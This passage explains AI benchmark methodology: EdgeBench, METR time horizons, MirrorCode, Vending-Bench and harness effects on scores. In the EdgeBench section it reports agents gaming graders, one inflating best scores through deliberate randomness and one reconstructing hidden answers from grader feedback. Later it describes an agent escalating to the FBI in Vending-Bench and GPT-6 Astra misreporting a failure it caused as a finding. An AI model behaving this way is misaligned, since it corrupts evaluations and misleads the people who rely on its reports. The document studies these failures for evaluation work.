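Six days after Epoch published its first results, the Chinese company ByteDance reported a finding that seems to be the opposite. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including software projects, scientific problems, office work, mathematical proofs and games. The tasks take human experts an average of 57 hours. An agent can test its work locally and submit it repeatedly to a hidden grader, which returns a score, test results or criticism.

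Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far rose along a curve called a log-sigmoid:

*S*(*t*) = *S*_max / (1 + (*t*_mid / *t*)^*β*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the score after *t* hours, *S*_max is the level that the curve approaches, *t*_mid is the time needed to reach half that level, and *β* controls how steeply the score rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, setting *S*_max to 55, *t*_mid to 49 minutes and *β* to 1 comes close to the published scores:

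| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 39.1 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Measured | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |

Each doubling of the time brings a smaller gain. Going from two hours to four added 6.7 points, and going from four to eight added 4.1. With these values, the formula predicts less than two more points from another 12 hours.

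To explain the curve, Zhu and colleagues assume that solving one part of a task helps with the others. For example, a program has to run before anyone can debug it. An agent progresses slowly at first because it has little to build on, and slows again at the end because little is left to do.

The fit is very close, with an R² of 0.998, partly because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps and plateaus in individual tasks. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the formula to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point.

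A best-so-far score also rises when an agent learns nothing, because more attempts give it more chances to get lucky. While developing a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, the researchers found an agent deliberately making its results more random. Over 311 submissions, its average score was 484 and its best was 1,501. In a physics task, another agent used the errors reported by the grader to reconstruct the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers revised or removed the affected tasks.

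Researchers tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways to separate the effect of experience from luck. It scored 43.0 working continuously for 12 hours, and 36.1 when it made six fresh two-hour attempts and kept the best result. Luck therefore can't explain all of the improvement. But some of the 6.9-point difference may come from having time to finish a big job rather than from learning how to do it better.

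### Why the same models improved in one test and not the other

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the highest scores in EdgeBench, yet neither improved at Earthborne Rangers. An important difference is that when an agent fixes a bug in EdgeBench, the bug stays fixed even if the agent no longer remembers the fix. In EBR-bench, each playthrough starts from the beginning and only the notes and summaries carry over, so the agent has to work out general lessons from one game and apply them in the next.

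EdgeBench also gives more feedback than EBR-bench, whose players have eight practice games and have to discover what the objectives are. In one EdgeBench task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves. The grader scored each part separately, so the agent could find the weakest part and work on that. The agent made 224 submissions in 12 hours. Only 27 noticeably improved its best score, but together they helped raise it from 42.8 to 67.0.

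The scoring rules make the results look further apart than they are. If EBR-bench reported the best of all ten playthroughs, scores would rise even for a player who learned nothing. If that player's scores varied by two objectives from game to game, the best of ten games would be about two objectives higher than the best of two by luck alone. EdgeBench's average can also rise while scores on some tasks stay flat, and many of its tasks did have long plateaus.

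Another explanation, from Epoch, is that models remain limited by what they were trained on. More than half of EdgeBench's tasks involve software engineering, science or machine learning, where models have probably had far more relevant training than in an obscure board game. Neither benchmark can show how much this matters, because their tasks differ in many other ways.

Newer models may be getting better at both kinds of learning. On 18 EdgeBench tasks where models began at similar levels, the best models' two-hour gains roughly doubled every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. The higher learning scores on EBR-bench in October fit that trend, although they come from a single game.

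The two benchmarks also gave different results on how much of a session a model should keep. In EdgeBench, Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. In EBR-bench, the same model scored 3.4 points higher when it compacted sooner. That gain is less than one objective and may be noise. The difference between the benchmarks could also be real, because an agent working on a program needs to remember its details, whereas most details of a finished board game no longer matter. A compaction setting that works well on one long task could therefore make a model look unable to learn on another.

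## Tasks that take people days or weeks

A playthrough of Earthborne Rangers takes a person an afternoon, but many professional projects take weeks. A model that does well for an afternoon may fail on a longer project, because it can miss an early mistake and keep building on it. To measure how long a project a model can handle, researchers need to know how long the same work takes people, and longer work is more expensive to time.

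METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. It gives a model's limit in hours of human work.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person about a second and the hardest more than a day. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that two people finish in two hours and eight hours counts as a four-hour task.

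METR then chooses a harness for the model and fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. After that, it runs the model six to eight times on each task in a larger set. A program marks most attempts as pass or fail, and staff review suspicious passes for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If a task takes people a time *t*, the formula for the model's chance of success is

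*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch formula with a slope added and the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

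With *h* at 12 hours and *β* at 0.4, which is close to the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives these chances:

| Human time | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 98% | 90% | 81% | 65% | 50% | 40% | 31% |

To find the 80% horizon, set *P* to 0.8. The exponential term then has to equal 1/0.8 − 1, or 1/4, so *β* × log₂(*h*/*t*) must equal ln 4, which is about 1.386. Rearranging gives

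*t*₈₀ = *h* / 2^(1.386/*β*)

In the example, 1.386/0.4 is about 3.47, and 2^3.47 is about 11. Dividing 12 hours by 11 gives an 80% horizon of 65 minutes.

The same calculation for 99% reliability uses ln 99 instead of ln 4 and gives a horizon of 15 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is the time people take to do a task. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon has an even chance of success on average across 12-hour tasks, but its chance on each task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

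Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task ended the same way 83% of the time. They would expect about 60% if each run were an independent draw from the curve. Eight runs on one task therefore give much less information than one run on each of eight tasks.

METR also requires a long task to be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system might count, since each fix can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

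*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using a larger set of tasks released in January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's was five hours and 20 minutes.

### Running out of hard tasks

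The larger set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the other 26. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, and very few take more than 16, so the best models' scores soon showed the ceiling effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which spans almost four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

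Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR published the result on 8 May 2026 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos had clearly done better than earlier models on long tasks, but METR couldn't tell how far beyond 16 hours its ability extended.

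A handful of tasks can change these estimates a lot. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the difference came from four machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never done. These tasks require optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at, so METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how noisy the measure is. Contamination could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found that the high scores on them seemed legitimate.

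Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for the same models. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

### Different curves through the same results

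The choice of curve also affects the estimate, sometimes in an unexpected direction. As an experiment, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. When a model occasionally fails one, the best fit is a flatter curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve can be steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length but stays above 80% for longer tasks than before. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

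METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 on the 50% horizon and a factor of two on the 80% horizon. Most gave recent models a lower 50% horizon than the official method did. One of the simplest, which used the same slope for every model, best predicted results on unseen tasks.

The slopes also make it hard to compare successive models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which implies a *β* of about 0.7. The 50% horizon therefore rose by about a third between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, while the 80% horizon more than tripled. The models may really have become more reliable, but a few failures on very short tasks could account for some of the change.

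Measures of how long tasks take people are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, just as the top scorers on an exam are likely to have been lucky. Based on a simulation, METR estimated that correcting for this would reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

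A doubling of the time horizon may represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the difficulty added by each doubling of human time to vary. They estimated that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute ones. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. The researchers' estimates also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method did.

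The best models passed the flat stretch long ago, so it now matters mostly for the history of the trend. But there could be another flat stretch among tasks that take people weeks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that longer tasks won't necessarily follow the roughly straight line that fits most current tasks, so extending the trend to months of work is a guess about tasks that nobody has built.

### What critics say

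In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The tasks seldom require an agent to deal with other agents, use a scarce resource carefully or avoid a serious mistake, and a program has to be able to score them. Witkin adds that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people.

METR had itself described most of these features of the tasks. It answers that the horizon measures performance on tidy, self-contained tasks and that people shouldn't read more into it. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It also found similar growth in other fields, although the horizons there were very different.

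The criticism of the human sample matters more for how long the horizons are than for how fast they grow. If METR's professionals took twice as long as they should have on every task, every model's horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the bias changed with task length, which is possible because so few of the longest tasks have measured human times.

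A second complaint is that many of the tasks test skills that companies deliberately train their models in. *How to game the METR plot* observes that an earlier set had only 14 tasks in the range that then separated the best models, and that many of these were in cybersecurity and machine learning. Solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The post argues that a model can improve more at these skills than at anything else, not that the companies are cheating. METR has since added tasks, but they still come from the same fields.

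The most serious challenge comes from data on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's formula to these figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index would predict horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

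Part of the gap comes from how people measure time. METR's professionals start with no knowledge of the project, whereas an OpenAI researcher who estimates that a job would take two hours already knows the code. Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals. Even after allowing for that, a gap of a factor of three or four remains.

Some of the rest may come from impossible requests. If one real task in five is too vague to complete or depends on a broken tool, no model can reach 80% at any task length. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures for this, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain, so the 50% horizon is a safer basis for comparison. Even so, the data are a good reason not to assume that an agent can handle jobs at work as long as its benchmark horizon.

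### METR's longer tasks

In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new tasks are more open-ended, and some would take people far longer than the old ones, by METR's estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier warning about 16 hours therefore applied to the old tasks, and models have since completed much longer ones.

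Timing people on such tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on each. That is 3,200 hours of specialist work, at an estimated cost of more than $1 million. At $150 an hour, the work would cost $480,000, but testers also have to pay for failed attempts, and some people will give up partway through a 32-hour task.

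Testers can save money by having an AI judge estimate how long a task would take a person, after calibrating the judge on tasks with known human times. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* mentions this among several cheaper approaches, though many of the resulting measures wouldn't be in human hours. Another reason it gives to expect trouble with longer tasks is that most jobs taking a person 16 hours or more aren't self-contained. The person has to ask colleagues questions, wait for results and change the plan.

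### Rebuilding a program without its source

Epoch AI and METR created long tasks more cheaply by using existing software. In their benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Testers can run the original program on any input to get the correct output, and its existence shows that the task is possible.

Each task in MirrorCode is to recreate one of 25 programs without seeing its source code. The programs include command-line utilities, interpreters and tools for compression and cryptography. The model gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run to see the output of any command. It has to work out how to organise the new program and write it so that its output matches the original's exactly.

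The tests come from the original program's test suite, real data, and cases written with the help of language models. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. An agent could pass the tests it can see by storing their answers in a table, so the testers hide an average of 34% of the tests. A solution has to pass every test, including the hidden ones. While it works, the agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes but gets no score on the hidden ones, so it can't reconstruct their answers from feedback as an agent did in EdgeBench's physics task.

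Other safeguards are meant to prevent cheating. The agent has no internet access, so it can't download the source code. The testers score its code on a separate system where the original program isn't installed, so the code can't secretly pass commands to the original. The scoring program runs where the agent can't access it and compares only the two programs' outputs. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded with the current harness.

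Contamination is harder to prevent. The original programs are open source, so models have probably seen the code in training. Yet models rebuilt several programs that passed the benchmark's memorisation screen and failed on some that didn't, which is the opposite of what one would expect if memory explained most of the results. Epoch AI accepts that memory may still help. The benchmark also requires each program to be written in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Remembering the original code would help an agent less if it has to write the program in Ada, but agents could also do worse in Ada because they have seen less of it.

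Long tasks need large budgets. According to Epoch AI, many coding benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per attempt, even for work that would take a person weeks. The MirrorCode leaderboard allows an agent up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Under earlier rules with no time limit, a single run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The same run would now be stopped after seven days, so an agent that fails on the largest programs may do so partly because it runs out of time.

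The leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs in two languages, with three attempts at each, or 90 runs per model. If every run cost as much as the 19-day run, testing one model would cost $234,000.

In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. This took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. At $150 an hour, even two weeks of the engineer's time would cost $12,000.

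The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and the one they failed involved an obscure command for editing dates. Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect, which seems right, but a score that requires every test to pass would count it as zero. Such a score is a poor guide to how much of a program works.

The 2 to 17 weeks is an estimate, not a measured time. In 40-hour weeks, that is 80 to 680 hours, far more than any task in METR's older set. But one near-success doesn't prove that the model's 50% horizon is that long. METR hadn't published a horizon for Opus 4.7. Even on the curve for Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, the chance of success is about 25% for an 80-hour task and about 9% for a 680-hour task.

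Gotree might also be less of a single long task than it seems. The estimate averages between a quarter of a day and two days for each of the 40 commands, and METR wouldn't count 40 independent jobs as one long task. But the commands presumably share much of their code, and the agent has to design the structure that connects them.

MirrorCode is also easier than most professional projects because the agent always knows exactly what the finished program should do, while human developers often have to learn this from customers whose requirements change. In its latest description of the benchmark, Epoch AI says it is not fully solved, so models still fail on some programs even with a perfect specification and a budget of billions of tokens.

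### Keeping score in money

Tests of open-ended work can use money as a score. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. Each decision is easy, so the test mainly measures whether the agent can keep making sensible decisions over a very long session.

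The models of that time were erratic. The best made a good profit in most runs but lost control in others, for instance after assuming that an order had arrived when it hadn't. One agent decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so running out of memory doesn't fully explain them. Those models are long out of date, but the design still has its main advantage. Profit has no obvious maximum, so scores are slower to bunch together at the top.

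METR has also tried a measure based on money, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people needed about 16 hours of work, or around $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

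Six models then worked on the contest with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human figure is very uncertain because it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. The agents also started from a version that people had improved 78 times, so the easy gains were gone.

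### Work that needs a human judge

A program can check gotree's output or add up a vending machine's profits, but it can't measure whether a game is good to play. In March 2026 a researcher at METR (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build simplified text versions of the card games Slay the Spire and Balatro, expecting it to fail. The researcher played each for about two hours and found both mostly playable.

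Both recreated games had many faults. In Slay the Spire, some cards had slightly wrong effects, many events were missing and the map was hard to follow. In Balatro, some vouchers didn't work, and one screen cut off the card descriptions. The researcher blamed some of the gaps on the instructions, which had left out one of Balatro's features. Building either game to the same standard would have taken the researcher an estimated two to eight weeks, and the two runs cost about $20 and $6.

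In July the researcher examined the Slay the Spire version more closely and found more problems that take a while to appear or that only an experienced player would notice. This fitted a wider impression that models' work often looks good at first but worse on inspection, while a first look is usually a better guide to the quality of a person's work. Testers who judge long projects after a quick look may therefore overrate models.

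That impression is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. One person graded the games without a fixed marking scheme and knew that a model had made them. Nobody built a human version for comparison, and two weeks of hurried human work might also look worse on a second inspection. Testers can learn more from this result about how to grade than about how good Opus 4.6 was.

METR's November update put the models' time horizon at about a working week, but it also found that they fell short, whatever the task's length, on some work that only people can grade. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

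Epoch AI tests models on work done by its own staff. The October round had 11 tasks, from designing a graphic to drafting a short research article, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the work, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A marking scheme might give credit for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing a clear report, but the main conclusion was wrong, and a reader who didn't check the set-up would have believed it.

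In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, while a human designer produced a simple one. But the model did well enough on plainer charts that Epoch AI removed that task from the test and partly automated it. Dropping tasks that models can do lowers the average score, as adversarial filtering does, so anyone comparing rounds has to check that the tasks are the same.

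No model met the employee standard in Hong's November round either, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a gap you wouldn't expect from their roughly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With so few tasks, part of the gap could be luck.

The models' weaknesses were mostly in judgment. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a tester who used them as graders would probably have scored them too highly.

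## Checking whether a failure is a real limit

GPT-6 Astra reported empty answers as a finding about other models, a mistake that human evaluators also make. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on SecEval, a set of cybersecurity questions, and it scored 0.3% with the benchmark's original settings. Those settings allow five tokens per answer, but the cloud service hosting the model rejects any limit below 16. Every request therefore produced an error message, and the 0.3% came from letters in those messages that happened to match the right answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

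An evaluator can catch most errors like this one by asking six questions about a failure, in this order:

| Question | Sign of a problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Are the item and its grader sound? | Every strong model fails, or several agree on an answer that the key rejects | Run a known solution through the grader and have a specialist check the key |
| Did the model see what it needed? | Empty or irrelevant replies, or a score below random guessing | Read the exact text that the model received |
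| Did it run out of tokens or refuse? | Replies that break off or contain no answer | Count these cases separately and rerun the cut-off ones with more tokens |
| Did the harness hold it back? | The model forgets what it learned or repeats its work | Try a second harness, such as the developer's own |
| Would more attempts or effort help? | Few runs, occasional successes, or a score that still rises with effort | Repeat the runs and raise the effort until the score levels off |
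| Do people succeed under the same conditions? | No human results, or people had more time, memory or tools | Give people the same information, controls and budget |

The checks that take the least work come first, and the later ones depend on them. For example, running 300 attempts at an item is pointless if its answer key is wrong.

### The item and its grader

Flawed items accounted for many of the failures on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so a failure that all models share is a reason to suspect the item, though not proof that it is flawed. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions on which most of their models disagreed with the answer key. An automated checker with a search engine examined 998 of them. It confirmed that the key was wrong on 238, but on 653 the key was right and the models were wrong. Deleting every flagged question would have removed almost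 three questions the models had really got wrong for each one with a faulty key.

The grader can also mark a correct answer wrong. Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% on one benchmark when its replies had to match the answer key exactly, and 80.0% when the same replies only had to begin with the right answer. Evaluators who save the raw replies can therefore correct a grading error without running the model again.

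Leaving unreadable replies out of the calculation can instead inflate a model's score. On a task about the causes of software vulnerabilities, the grader could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies. Both were correct, so the benchmark's formula gave the model 100%. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong gives 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues used clearer settings and a better method of reading answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

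### What reached the model

Some models fail because of a detail in the prompt that others ignore. The prompt for CyberMetric, another of these benchmarks, showed the answer format with a placeholder where the answer should go. Six of the ten models handled the prompt correctly. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, two models mostly returned nothing, and one continued the instructions instead of answering the question. Removing the placeholder fixed all four. Because most models could handle the original prompt, a tester might easily have blamed the other four models rather than the prompt.

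The connection to the model can fail too. Companies other than the developer often host models whose weights are public, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares the results from different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or shortened replies, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model from 2025, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through the best hosts and below 40% through the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment to measure how much trouble the hosts cause, but it normally resolves such errors before it publishes a score.

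OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS performed equally well at low, medium and high reasoning effort on one host, because the host never received the setting. Anyone looking at those results might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help the model.

### Running out of tokens

On Chess Puzzles, a model could fail to submit a move because it hit either of two token limits. Generality Labs' audit found this problem in several Claude configurations. Most current models can write at most 128,000 tokens in one reply, and the benchmark also sets a token budget for each puzzle, now a million. The old version of the benchmark scored a reply that hit the per-reply limit as no answer, even if the model had plenty of its puzzle budget left.

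The new version asks the model to continue. If the whole budget runs out, the model makes its final move at the lowest reasoning effort. The harness marks that move as forced because a rushed guess after a million tokens is weaker evidence of the model's chess ability than a move it submitted within the budget.

The auditors also wanted refusals and blocked replies reported separately from wrong moves. Epoch AI found that content filters had stopped only 25 of 14,800 attempts (0.17%), too few to have much effect overall. But if all 25 had occurred in one model's run of 100 puzzles, they could have lowered its score by up to 25 points.

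The audit also found problems with the records. Token budgets and the model used as a judge had varied within what Epoch AI labelled as one version of the benchmark, so two scores with the same label might have come from different tests. Epoch AI also couldn't establish which version of Stockfish had chosen the correct moves. The auditors still approved the benchmark.

A benchmark can also cut a model off before it answers, even when the model is far from its token limit. RedSage-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, stops a model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 starts a new line while reasoning, before it gives an answer, so the grader had nothing to score. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

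### ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games in July 2026. This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had beaten Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

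OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old moves. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored. This doesn't establish which model was better, because Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games and Sol's came from a different set. In the original harness, Sol's own scores on the two sets differed too much to treat the sets as interchangeable.

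The discovery also affects how to interpret the failures that ARC Prize had analysed in May. Its staff found that GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but then moved on to others. A model might well do that if it lost its reasoning after each move. People reading a transcript can easily forget that the model, unlike them, couldn't see the whole game at once.

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features, which for Astra meant preserving its hidden reasoning between requests and compacting long sessions. ARC Prize reports these results for the semi-private games, with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

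| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

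Astra mainly needed a better record of the game, since it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning turned off. An evaluator who saw only the standard harness results would probably conclude that it needed to think harder about each move, because its score there rises from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum.

Preserved reasoning also can't easily explain the result with reasoning turned off, because there should have been little or no reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or something else about how the adapter keeps the session, presumably caused much of that gap. ARC Prize didn't test the features separately.

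Small differences within the table may be noise. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so it's unclear whether Astra does better with no reasoning than with low effort in the standard harness. The 99.9% is the best of six runs that all scored at least 96.7%. Surprisingly, Astra cost least at maximum effort in both harnesses, probably because a model that has figured out a game needs fewer moves. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. A run stopped at that limit would have scored zero on every level it hadn't reached.

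The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models that use the same plain interface and must choose what to write down. The 99.9% measures how well Astra plays with the memory features its developer built for it. The higher figure is the right one for judging whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games, because a model that learns almost all of them in one harness clearly has the ability. Its failures in the standard harness show a narrower limit in how well it can work from its own notes. ARC Prize reasonably argues that a future AGI should be able to manage with those notes, but this is a different requirement from learning the games.

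Comparisons between models have to use the same harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web acknowledges that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

A harness can also give a model too much help. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness built by hand for one of the games. The model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The harness contained a strategy for the first game that was useless in the second. Evaluators can detect this problem by testing a harness on tasks that its designers haven't seen.

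François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledges that comparisons are less even when each company uses its own settings, but considers this acceptable if the settings and the cost are reported. This rule seems sensible for finding limits, since a model with a general memory feature still has to solve the game itself.

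### When the harness makes little difference

METR found no such effect on its software tasks. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares METR's harnesses with the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, lets the model act, look at the result and act again. The other, Triframe, has one copy of the model give advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

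METR resampled its results many times to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The researcher who ran the comparison also checked for unfair failures. Where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's harness, the researcher read the transcripts and found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. Claude Code might also have needed more tokens, so the researcher plotted each agent's score at different token counts, treating unfinished runs as failures. Opus 4.5's curve in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off by its limit of 8 million tokens, so the researcher ran it again with 32 million, but the time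 horizon barely changed.

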